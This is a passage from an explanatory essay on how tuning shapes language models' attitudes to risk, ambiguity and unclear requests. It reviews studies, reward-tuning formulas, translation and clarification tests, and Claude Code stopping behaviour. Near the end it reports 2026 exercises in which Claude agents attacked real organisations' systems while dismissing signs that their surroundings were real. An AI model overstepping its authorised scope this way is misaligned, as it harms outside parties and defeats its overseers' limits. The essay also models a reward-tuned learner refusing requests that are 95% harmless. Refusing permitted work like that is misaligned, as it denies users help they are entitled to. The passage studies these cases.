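Ouyang and colleagues conclude that training creates a caution that instructions can't easily override. But the version trained only on harmlessness followed the instructions more closely than the original did, and only the version trained on all three ignored them. In another task, that version divided money between shares and bonds, putting 3.92, 3.43 and 3.61 out of 10 into shares in the same three conditions. It took slightly more risk when told to be averse than when told to be neutral. A strong preference for safety wouldn't produce that order, but a model that had become less responsive to instructions might.

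The $10 investment question doesn't make clear whether the winnings include the stake. An investor loses the stake 67% of the time and otherwise wins 2.5 times the stake. If the winnings are added to the stake, each dollar invested gains 15.5 cents on average. If they include the stake, each dollar loses 17.5 cents on average, and a risk-neutral investor should put in nothing. The drop from $5.65 to $1.05 is still a real change in behaviour, because both versions of the model were given the same question, but they may have interpreted the offer differently.

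Ouyang and colleagues also used Mistral to judge from earnings calls how each firm planned to change its capital spending, on a scale from −1 (substantial decrease) to 1 (substantial increase). The average score fell from 0.124 with the original model to 0.001 with the version trained on all three qualities. They regard this as excessive caution that could lead to underinvestment. However, the task asks what a firm plans to do, and a risk-averse reader can still report an ambitious plan accurately. "No change" and "no information" both score zero, so the average may have fallen because the model stopped giving definite answers. The two models' scores were almost uncorrelated, which also suggests that the trained model wasn't making more cautious versions of the original's forecasts.

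Ouyang and colleagues estimate that, across all five models, a 10% rise in the score on ethics questions lowers willingness to take risks by 2% to 8%. They asked each model the same questions 500 times, but the estimate still depends on only five models. Mistral had the largest improvement in ethics and one of the largest falls in risk-taking. GPT-4o, which already answered more than 90% of the ethics questions correctly, hardly changed on either measure.

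Training on helpfulness alone or honesty alone made all of Mistral's direct answers risk-averse, just as training on harmlessness did. The helpfulness and honesty examples didn't contain the word "risk", so that word can't explain their effect. Since examples about different virtues had the same effect, the cause could be something they share, such as the polite voice of an assistant, or just further training on a small dataset. Training another copy of Mistral on 178 unrelated examples would help rule out further training alone as the cause.

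### Comparing base models with tuned ones

Ordinary commercial tuning seems to have a much smaller effect. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave several models a 13-question survey that financial planners use to measure clients' risk tolerance. One question offers a choice between $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 and a 5% chance of $100,000. Higher scores mean more tolerance. Between the base and tuned versions, the score fell from 27.76 to 25.64 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 26.92 to 22.72 for Qwen 2.5 7B. All four scores are in the survey's "average" range.

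The tuned versions differed far more in how they responded to instructions. With prompts that encouraged boldness or caution, the base Llama model's score ranged only from 21.36 to 31.16, while the tuned version's ranged from 14.69 to 42.15. The Qwen models showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. Here tuning made attitudes to risk easier to change, whereas it had the opposite effect on the Mistral model trained on all three virtues. Unlike the 178 examples of good behaviour, a developer's full tuning includes a great deal of practice at following instructions.

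A base model's score may not reflect a preference, since random answers to a questionnaire also produce a middling total. Wang and colleagues checked for consistency by offering the models pairs of randomly generated gambles and looking for a function that predicted their choices. The best function predicted 93.88% of the tuned Llama model's choices but only 69.60% of the base model's, when guessing would be right about half the time. For Qwen, the figures were 82.72% and 74.86%. Tuning clearly made the choices more systematic. It is harder to say whether tuning also made the models more cautious, because the base models didn't have much of a consistent attitude to start with.

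Training for reasoning may have a different effect. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with human subjects and with an ideal agent that maximises its average payoff. Reasoning models behaved much like the ideal agent, and their choices changed little when the researchers reordered the options or described gains as losses. Conversational models were less rational, and both changes affected their choices. Ge and colleagues also compared pairs of open models and identified training for mathematical reasoning as a likely cause of the difference.

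Developers often train mathematical reasoning with rewards from an automatic checker, so some reward tuning may bring a model closer to risk neutrality. If so, whether reward tuning makes models cautious will depend on what earns the reward. The evidence isn't entirely consistent, though. The reasoning model that Wang and colleagues tested, a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, made the least predictable choices of all, with only 60.12% matching the best function.

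Ge and colleagues' study also comes a little closer to ambiguity than the other comparisons. Some of its gambles came with stated odds and others with past results, which leave the exact odds uncertain. Conversational models behaved very differently in the two cases, while reasoning models behaved similarly, perhaps because they treat past frequencies much like stated probabilities. However, a model can still estimate the odds from past results, which it can't do with Ellsberg's unknown urn.

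Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, compared older and newer versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Larger and newer models were more rational on questions about beliefs, such as how to update a forecast, but on questions about preferences their answers were more like people's, mistakes included. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of six preference questions, while the later Claude 3 Opus gave it to four.

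In one of these questions, the player receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. Most people take the certain $500. In another, the player receives $2,000 and then chooses between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Most people gamble. Both questions offer the same final amounts, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, so a player who gambles in only one of them is reacting to how the choice is described.

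Bini and colleagues conjecture that RLHF partly explains why the more advanced models give human-like answers, since it trains models on human preferences. But newer models also differ from older ones in size and training data, and Anthropic had already used RLHF on Claude 2, which gave the fewest human-like answers of the three Claude models. The preference score also combines attitudes to risk with attitudes to delay, so a high score isn't evidence of ambiguity aversion in particular.

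There is better evidence that tuning causes a bias towards doing nothing. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that language models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. Most models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording the question could reverse their advice. After comparing models with and without fine-tuning, they concluded that both biases probably come from the tuning that turns a model into a chatbot.

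This can't explain the urn results, because a player has to draw from one urn or the other, and neither choice counts as doing nothing. But outside the laboratory, the two biases would be easy to confuse. An agent that declines to install an untested software update might be avoiding unknown odds, or it might decline even if it knew the exact chance of failure.

### An experiment that could find the cause

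The missing experiment is to give Ellsberg's bets to the same model at each stage of its training. Olmo 3 would be a good candidate, since Karouzos and colleagues have already used versions from different stages to study how varied its answers are. Researchers could compare the base model with the versions produced after instruction tuning, preference training and training with an automatic checker.

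Base models make this comparison difficult because they don't reliably answer questions. Every version would need the same prompt format, perhaps a list of unrelated choices with answers filled in, followed by the urn bet. The researchers would first check that each version chose an urn with 30 winning balls over one with 20, whichever urn was listed first. They would have to leave out any version that failed, as Olmo 3 Instruct might.

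For the versions that passed, the researchers should read the probabilities the model gives each answer, average them over both orders and both winning colours, and vary the known odds to find where the model switches. That would show whether tuning had made the model more averse to ambiguity or only more decisive. Two-ball bets, unlikely events, losses and compound odds would help show why the model avoids the unknown urn, and bets in an unfamiliar setting would reduce the influence of textbooks.

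If the base model already switched at 48 winning balls and later versions did the same, the preference would have come from the text the model learned to predict. A change after instruction tuning would suggest that the model learned the preference from the example answers. But other models often write those answers, and some of them may be reward-tuned, so the preference could still come from another model's rewards.

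A change in ambiguity aversion after reward tuning might have come from further training of any kind. To check this, researchers could also make three copies of the instruction-tuned model and train one on human preferences, one on mathematics with a checker, and one on a similar amount of ordinary text. If only the copy trained on human preferences became more averse to unknown odds, the raters' judgements would be the likely source.

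## Why does reward tuning favour familiar answers?

Until someone runs that experiment, theory is the best guide to how reward tuning could affect a model's choice between urns. Most of the theory comes from research on a different problem, output narrowing (often called mode collapse), in which a model's answers become less varied after tuning. Researchers disagree about the cause, but most of their explanations use the same formula, which describes the model that reward tuning would produce if it worked perfectly.

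### The best model under a penalty

Take one prompt and all its possible answers. Let *P*₀(*y*) be the probability that the reference model gives answer *y*, *P*(*y*) the probability that the tuned model gives it, and *r*(*y*) the reward it earns. Reward tuning looks for the *P* that maximises

Σ *P*(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ *P*(*y*) log(*P*(*y*)/*P*₀(*y*)).

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the tuned model has moved from the reference model. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving, so the tuned model stays near the reference model when β is large and can move further to gain reward when β is small.

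Without the penalty, the model would do best by putting all its probability on the answer with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. To find the best model with the penalty, define

*Q*(*y*) = *P*₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for *r*(*y*) and substituting the result into the first expression turns it into

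β log *Z* − β Σ *P*(*y*) log(*P*(*y*)/*Q*(*y*)).

*Z* doesn't depend on the tuned model, and the remaining sum is the KL divergence between *P* and *Q*, which can't be negative. The expression is therefore highest when *P* equals *Q*. In the best tuned model, an answer's probability is proportional to its probability before tuning times exp(reward/β).

The formula is easiest to use as a comparison between two answers, because *Z* cancels:

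*Q*(A)/*Q*(B) = *P*₀(A)/*P*₀(B) × exp((*r*(A) − *r*(B))/β).

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio to show how easily a model's answers can narrow. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1. If β is 0.001, which the paper describes as a common setting, the higher-reward answer becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

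*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that the best penalised model gives some probability to every answer the reference model could produce, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. The proof is right, but it doesn't rule out collapse in practice, because an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never appear.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

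If two answers earn the same reward, the formula doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose a user asks the model to name any fruit, and the reference model answers "apple" 60% of the time and "pear" 40% of the time. If raters had no preference between fruits, those percentages would stay the same after tuning.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters do have a preference, because people like text that is familiar and easy to process. They call this typicality bias and model it as a bonus in the reward:

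*r*(*y*) = *v*(*y*) + α log *P*₀(*y*).

Here *v*(*y*) is how good the answer really is, and α is how much raters favour text that the reference model finds likely. Putting this reward into the formula gives

*Q*(*y*) ∝ *P*₀(*y*)^(1 + α/β) × exp(*v*(*y*)/β).

The bonus raises the old probability to a power greater than 1, which shifts probability toward answers that were already likely. If α/β is 4, the power is 5. "Apple" and "pear" are equally good answers, so only the first factor matters. Since 0.60⁵ is about 0.078 and 0.40⁵ is about 0.010, the tuned model answers "apple" about 88% of the time, up from 60%.

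Zhang and colleagues measured the bias using HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, then calculated how likely each response was under two large base models. The likelier response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. A response that was clearly the likelier of its pair had a 17 or 19 percentage point higher chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating than one that was clearly the less likely (one standard deviation either side of the average), depending on the base model. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65.

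In four other preference datasets, which mostly lacked separate correctness ratings, the preferred response was the more likely one about 54% to 62% of the time. The preferences in one of these datasets came from GPT-4, so the bias there doesn't come directly from humans.

These figures are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The HelpSteer estimates use the average log probability per token, while α in the formula multiplies the log probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token response, an estimate of 0.57 on the per-token average equals about 0.003 on the formula's scale, and with β at 0.1 the power would be only 1.03. Very short answers could show a much stronger effect. Some of the measured bias may also be a response to quality, because a clearly written answer can be both more likely and more helpful than an equally correct but muddled one.

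Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no further training. For example, instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes with their probabilities. The most typical reply is then a varied list rather than one particular joke. In creative writing, this increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. When writing poems, a preference-tuned version of Tülu 3 retained 23.8% of the base model's variety with ordinary prompts and 66.8% with the new prompt.

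Asking for probabilities along with the answers may not add much variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that the method does about as well as asking for all the answers at once, and sometimes slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues' own human raters scored the variety of jokes at 1.83 out of 4 for ordinary prompts, 2.93 for a plain request for five jokes, and 3.01 when the request also asked for probabilities. The probabilities made more of a difference for poems, where the scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. In either case, the tuned model still had much of the missing variety but didn't produce it when asked for a single answer.

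### Raters who disagree

Familiarity isn't needed to produce narrowing if raters disagree about which answer is better. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, start from the Bradley–Terry model, under which a share *s* of raters preferring A to B implies a reward gap of log(*s*/(1 − *s*)). If the reference model finds the two answers equally likely, the tuned model's odds on A are

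(*s*/(1 − *s*))^(1/β).

With β at 1, the model would give each answer as often as raters prefer it. Slocum and colleagues report that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1. Setting β to 0.1 raises the odds to the tenth power, so if 80% of raters prefer an answer, the model gives it 99.9999% of the time. Even if only 55% prefer it, the model gives it 88% of the time.

They recommend splitting the penalty in two, with one weight for staying close to the reference model and another for keeping the answers varied. A developer could then preserve minority views without holding the model closer to the reference model. But they also found that quality fell when they gave variety too much weight, and they note that amplifying the majority can be useful. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the dataset they trained on, and much of that may have been carelessness. For example, if four raters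 in five pick the better proof and the fifth misreads it, the model shouldn't give the worse proof a fifth of the time.

Reward tuning can damage more than a model's default answer. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models on everyday decisions in which opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, lead to different but reasonable choices. Each model soon learned to choose one side by default, and with more training it also became worse at taking the other side when told to. Weakening the penalty made this worse. The model usually failed because it could no longer tell which answer matched the requested value, and refusal explained little of the failure. Training it only to recognise the matching answers restored much of the lost ability and left its default choice mostly unchanged.

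This limits what we can infer from the success of a prompt that asks for five jokes. Some narrowing affects only a model's first answer, but sufficiently one-sided training can also make the alternatives hard to elicit. However, Dierking and colleagues deliberately trained on one value at a time, while commercial tuning mixes many objectives.

### Narrowing when correct answers earn the same

An automatic checker scores answers consistently and does not favour familiar text. It typically gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer 0. By the ratio formula, correct answers then keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model, whatever the value of β. If one correct solution is a hundred times as likely as another under the reference model, the same is true under the optimal tuned model. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of the objective, since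 they want every good answer to have a high probability.

They tested this by training a small Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for each. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. Their correction gives larger rewards to correct answers that are less likely under the reference model. In many of the corrected runs, the model gave the two numbers almost equally often. In the notation above, the correction reverses typicality bias by setting α to −β for the correct answers. This makes the power zero, so the reference model's probabilities no longer affect how often the tuned model gives each correct answer.

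The ordinary runs narrowed more than the formula requires, however. It predicts that two answers with equal rewards will keep their ratio, not that one will disappear, and it gives no reason for a run to settle on the less likely number. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on how the model gets to the best policy. A model learns from answers it has sampled, so common answers receive more updates. In an idealised version of training without a penalty, the probabilities of answers *i* and *j* change according to

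d/dt log(*p*ᵢ/*p*ⱼ) = *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ*a*ⱼ,

where *a* is the amount by which an answer's reward exceeds the model's current average. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and a wrong answer has the remaining 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so each correct answer is 0.2 above average. The right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is positive, so the commoner answer pulls further ahead even though the checker scores both the same.

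Sinha and colleagues showed the effect in a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. A standard algorithm found both early in training but ended up almost always going to the one with more paths. When they divided each reward by how often the model reached that outcome, it kept visiting both. On a harder task, reconstructing three-dimensional structures from overhead views, the same change increased the share of valid solutions found by the model from 32% to 90%.

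They call collapse inevitable when training maximises expected reward, but in their equation the model drifts only if some answer is worse than the others. If every answer earns the same reward, none is above average and the ratio doesn't change. The drift also slows as the worse answer becomes rare. With a KL penalty, a model that reached the optimum would return its equally good answers to their old proportions, so narrowing of this kind must come from training that stops short of the optimum or fails to find it.

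### The stage at which variety disappears

These explanations all concern rewards or preferences, but in the Olmo 3 models that Karouzos and colleagues studied, most of the narrowing happened before reward tuning began. They measured how much a model's answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. The table shows how this variety changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

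| Version of Olmo 3 | Instruction tuning | DPO | Checker rewards | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Checker rewards only | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The two full versions went through the same methods in the same order, so the methods can't explain why they lost variety at different stages. Their training examples differed, though. Think learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by only two other models, while Instruct's examples came from more sources. Instruct's training started from the instruction-tuned version of Think and recovered some of the variety that version had lost. DPO then removed more variety from Instruct than from Think, perhaps because Instruct still had more of it.

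The last row doesn't fit the theory well. Those models were trained on checker rewards with no KL penalty, which should cause the most narrowing, yet they kept 93% of the variety. Training may not have changed them much, since they solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think. The type of reward also mattered. Models rewarded for following formatting instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, while those rewarded for working code kept 88%.

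Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping, because it consisted of different wrong answers. To separate out this effect, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among correct answers only. On one coding test, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of it came from removing errors. On mathematics, 57% to 64% of the loss remained, and on a test of following instructions, 83% did.

Other models also lose variety before preference training. In Zhang and colleagues' test of Tülu 3, the variety of poems fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after instruction tuning, and then to 10.8% after training on preferences. Raters' typicality bias can explain at most the second, smaller drop. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) trained models on example answers alone. The models' stories became less varied as the models fitted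 the examples more closely or trained on more of them. Among released models, larger ones produced more varied stories than smaller ones before tuning, but generally less varied stories afterward.

Training on examples doesn't have to narrow a model, though. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) compared four small instruction-tuned models with people rather than base models. They measured how similar two of a model's answers to the same prompt were, relative to two human answers. On survey questions, three of the four models were typically too repetitive, with ratios from 1.6 to 2.9. On programming problems, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote more varied code than human programmers. Further training on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from above and below.

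This fits the Olmo results if a model trained on examples ends up about as varied as those examples. Two teacher models provide little variety, and thousands of human programmers provide more. It also means that "narrow" depends on the comparison, since a tuned model can be less varied than its base model and still more varied than people.

### From narrowing to ambiguity aversion

Narrowing could still explain why tuned models choose the urn with known odds so much more consistently than people do. Suppose raters had the same preferences as Kocher and colleagues' subjects, 61% of whom chose the bag with known odds. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that gave both choices equal probability, Slocum and colleagues' formula turns that 61% into 99%. This is only a calculation, and nobody has shown that preference data contains enough such bets to matter. But it shows that a near-unanimous choice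 doesn't require an unusually strong aversion anywhere in the process.

The switching point is a better guide to a model's attitude, and narrowing leaves that point where it was. In the earlier example, the model switched at 48 winning balls. Its log odds of choosing a known urn with *k* winning balls were

0.4 + 0.2(*k* − 50).

Raising its probabilities to the power 5, as in the fruit example, multiplies the log odds by 5:

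2 + 1(*k* − 50).

The switching point is still 48, and it stays there if the narrowing comes from a majority of raters. The median subject in Kocher and colleagues' experiment was indifferent at 48 winning balls, so raters like those subjects would split evenly. The reward gap would then be zero, and the tuned model would switch at the same point as the median person.

The switching point moves only if the reward treats the urns differently. Suppose raters gave enough extra credit for choosing known odds to add 2 to the log odds of that choice, whatever the number of winning balls. The model would then switch at 46, which would make it more averse to ambiguity. If training instead rewarded the better average payoff, adding 1 to the log odds for each winning ball above 50 and subtracting 1 for each ball below, the model would switch at 49. It would then be less averse to ambiguity, even though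 its answers at most values of *k* would be more predictable.

The objective itself gives no extra credit for known odds. It depends only on the average reward, so it penalises neither variable scores nor unknown odds. During training, the updates average over the rewards that a bet on the unknown urn actually earns. If the bet wins half the time, it gains as much probability as a bet on an urn with a stated 50–50 mix. An objective that penalised ambiguity would need an additional rule, such as scoring each answer by the lowest average reward it might have.

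A model that is neutral about variance in reward can still appear risk averse about money or health. Suppose raters give 0 points to advice that leaves someone with nothing, 8 points to advice that earns $50, and 10 points to advice that earns $100. A sure $50 scores 8, and an even chance of $100 or nothing scores 5 on average. A model that maximises its average score will recommend the sure $50, and so will appear risk averse about money because of how the raters scored the outcomes. Raters who dislike unknown odds could pass on that dislike in the same way, but a loss of variety in the model's answers wouldn't be evidence that they had.

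Familiar answers aren't always safe. Karouzos and colleagues tested models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. Taking the most common of 16 answers, which normally helps correct occasional mistakes, made every model less accurate on these questions because the models tended to converge on the misconception.

### A risk-neutral learner that looks cautious

Reward tuning can also produce caution without any aversion to risk or ambiguity, if some mistakes cost more than others. Suppose training deducts 20 points for a harmful answer and 1 point for refusing a harmless request, and nothing otherwise. (The numbers are invented.) If a request has probability *h* of being harmful, answering it costs 20*h* points on average and refusing it costs 1 − *h*. Refusing is better whenever

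20*h* > 1 − *h*,

which means whenever *h* is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. A model that cares only about its average score will therefore refuse a request that is 95% likely to be harmless.

The tuned-policy formula amplifies the preference for refusing. At a 10% chance of harm, refusing scores 1.1 points higher on average. If the reference model was equally likely to answer or refuse and β is 0.1, the tuned model refuses with odds of about 60,000 to 1. These odds come only from comparing two average rewards, although an observer might conclude that the model can't tolerate uncertainty.

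The same learner can look reckless under a different reward. If a checker scores "I don't know" the same as a mistake, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining at any chance of being right, even 1%. If the preference about uncertainty were the learner's own, it wouldn't reverse when the reward changed.

To detect ambiguity aversion in refusals, an experimenter would have to hold the penalties and the average chance of harm constant and change only how well the model knows that chance. Suppose a request has a known 4% chance of harm. Under the penalties above, a model loses an average of 0.80 points by answering and 0.96 by refusing, so a risk-neutral model answers. If the chance of harm could instead be anywhere from 0% to 8%, with nothing to suggest that either end is likelier, the averages are the same and the risk-neutral model still answers. A model following the maxmin rule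 would refuse, because it compares the worst cases, which are a loss of 1.60 points for answering and 1 point for refusing.

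## What do models do when a request or its consequences are unclear?

Ordinary requests don't state what is uncertain, so a model has to notice the uncertainty before its attitude to uncertainty can affect what it does. For example, a user may type a question that has two meanings, or an agent may reach a computer that may not belong to its exercise. Tests with unclear requests include this step, but urn experiments don't, because their prompts state which odds are unknown.

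### Questions with more than one answer

"Who played Annie?" has at least three correct answers, because different actresses played the part in 1982, 1999 and 2014. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions, 575 of which were unclear in similar ways. On average, each unclear question could be split into 4.3 more specific ones.

The models typically answered more than 95% of unclear questions and hardly ever refused. The two Claude models asked for clarification most often, but in at most about 5% of their replies. Yet when Su and Cardie asked the models to judge whether a question was unclear, most did reasonably well, often identifying 60% to 80% of the unclear ones.

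That recognition rate overstates the models' ability, because most of them also called many clear questions unclear. A model that randomly labelled 70% of all questions unclear would catch about 70% of the unclear ones. GPT-4 made the opposite mistake. It recognised about 90% of the clear questions but only 15% to 27% of the unclear ones, so it often seems to have missed the second meaning.

The low rate of asking also depends partly on the test. The prompt told the models to answer the question, and nobody was there to reply if they asked one of their own. A reply that named all three actresses would presumably have counted as a direct answer, although most users would prefer it to a question.

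Su and Cardie repeated the test with relevant Wikipedia passages in the prompt. Average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on unclear ones, but the models asked for clarification even less often. The passages also made models more likely to call any question clear, and some models became worse at spotting the unclear ones, although passages about several productions of *Annie* should make it easier to see that the question is unclear. Su and Cardie think the models treat supporting text as a sign that the question has an answer.

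They blame training for the gap between recognising an unclear question and asking about it, since raters reward answers that seem helpful. That is plausible, but they tested no base models, so their results can't show when the gap arose. The ten models they tested are also old by now, with GPT-4.1 among the newest.

In *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models*, Gupta (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and one model each from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The 400 prompts left out necessary details, had several meanings, contradicted themselves or made no sense. Gupta counted a response as over-compliant if it gave a substantive answer when the prompt called for a question, a refusal or a deferral. Over-compliance rates ranged from 58.0% to 98.8%. Adding an instruction about clarification lowered the rate only for GPT-4.1 mini, so lack of permission to ask can't be the whole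 explanation.

Claude Haiku 4.5 also seemed at first to refuse a string of prompts with several meanings, but the refusals were an artefact of Gupta sending the prompts one after another in the same conversation. An observer could easily have mistaken these refusals for ambiguity aversion. A revised analysis, which gave each prompt its own conversation and ran the test three times, still found pervasive over-compliance.

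Researchers have begun to test newer models on longer jobs. *SWE-Clar* (2026) asks nine frontier models to build new software but leaves out some of the client's requirements. Each model gets a chance to clarify them, and then one copy of it builds the software and another answers questions about what the client wants. The answers show whether a model that built the wrong thing had found out what the client wanted, which a test of the finished software can't show.

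### How tuned models settle on one reading

Translation often forces a choice between readings, so it is a good way to find out which readings a model considers. In *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026) used ambiguous Chinese sentences, including one that can mean either "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". They sampled 50 English translations of each sentence from Qwen base models and their tuned versions, then sorted the translations by meaning. The table shows the results for the cat sentence, leaving out translations that were poor or meant something else.

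| Model | "The cat that protects its owner" (base → tuned) | "Protect the owner's cat" (base → tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40% → 100% | 42% → 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36% → 100% | 46% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4% → 0% | 86% → 100% |
| Qwen3 14B | 4% → 0% | 86% → 100% |

Each of the four tuned models settled on a single reading, but the two smaller models chose one and the two larger models chose the other. Someone using any one of these models would see the same translation every time and have no hint that the sentence could mean something else.

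Typicality bias would make the more common reading even more common, which is what happened with the larger models. The smaller models' base versions split too evenly between the readings for 50 samples to show which was more common. Another phrase, which can mean either "fully sealed package" or "all sealed packages", is harder to explain this way. The base version of Qwen3 14B gave the first reading 24% of the time and the second 70%, while the tuned version gave them 96% and 4% of the time. Raising probabilities to a higher power can't reverse their order, so tuning must also have changed which reading the model gave more often.

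Across their whole set of sentences, Mo and colleagues measured the variety of meanings with semantic entropy,

−Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of translations with meaning *i*. It is zero when every translation means the same thing. For Qwen2.5 7B, the average on unclear sentences fell from 1.61 in the base model to 0.44 in the tuned one. Mo and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes models overconfident.

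However, entropy on clear sentences fell almost as steeply, from 1.31 to 0.38. Across five pairs of base and tuned models, entropy was 19% to 24% higher for unclear sentences than for clear ones in the base models, and 16% to 33% higher in the tuned models. The proportional difference grew in four of the five pairs. The tuned models were therefore still sensitive to unclear wording, but their translations had become less varied in general. Some of that variety was worth losing, since tuning slightly raised the average quality of the translations, although the best of each 50 became slightly worse. The comparison can't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of any reward tuning that followed it.

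Written reasoning from the tuned Qwen3 32B shows that the model can either overlook a second reading or notice it and then dismiss it. Given a phrase that could mean "the gardener who tends the garden" or "take care of the garden's gardener", the model found only the first reading and wrote that there was no other. Given another that could mean "all damaged machinery" or "completely damaged machinery", it described both readings, rated the first as more natural, and concluded that the phrase was unambiguous.

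### Agents that stop to ask

If a chat model picks the wrong *Annie*, the user can ask again. An agent that can run code and send messages may act on its guess before anyone sees it, so clarifying questions matter more for agents.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has data on 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Claude Code had a user who could answer, unlike the models in Su and Cardie's test. Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is unclear, and urges other developers to do the same with their models.

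Not all of the agent's stops were about unclear requests, though. In a sample of completed turns, these were the most common reasons for stopping:

| Reason Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
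| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only about a quarter of the stops were to clarify a request or get approval for an action. Claude itself sorted the stops into these groups. Anthropic warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect how often it asks. Complex tasks also contain more decisions, so an agent that asked about a fixed share of its decisions would ask more questions on them without being any better at judging its own uncertainty.

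Asking is most useful before an action that nobody can undo. In a separate sample of about a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, Anthropic estimated that 0.8%, or roughly 8,000, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Most of the agents appeared to have some safeguard, such as limited permissions or a person who approved their actions. How often agents ask questions on complex coding tasks doesn't show whether they pause before an irreversible action.

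### Signs that a test was real

Caution would have been valuable in several incidents involving agents in 2026. Anthropic regularly gives its models cybersecurity exercises in which they must break into a target machine and retrieve hidden data. In four cases, the prompt said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected, and Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

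Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly written that their surroundings were simulated. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had discounted evidence that those surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The models went wrong in different ways in the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth.

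Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's systems and the fictional target had the same name. It almost never questioned this assumption. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real and decided that it was inside a complete replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped its attack. That may have been luck, because it carried on in most of Anthropic's reruns.

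Anthropic was most worried by Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite clear signs that it wasn't. Other copies of the model, shown the same signs one at a time without the history of the task, were much more likely to read them as evidence of a real system. Several times, Mythos 5 responded to such a sign by writing that its next step would succeed whether or not the system was real. Even if that was true, the harm the step could do depended entirely on whether it was.

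An agent following the maxmin rule would have treated the outside systems as real, because that was the worst possibility and the evidence suggested they were. A risk-neutral agent that cared enough about the harm would have done the same. Mythos 5 acted as if the more convenient possibility were certain, which is the opposite of ambiguity aversion.

### What stopped the attacks

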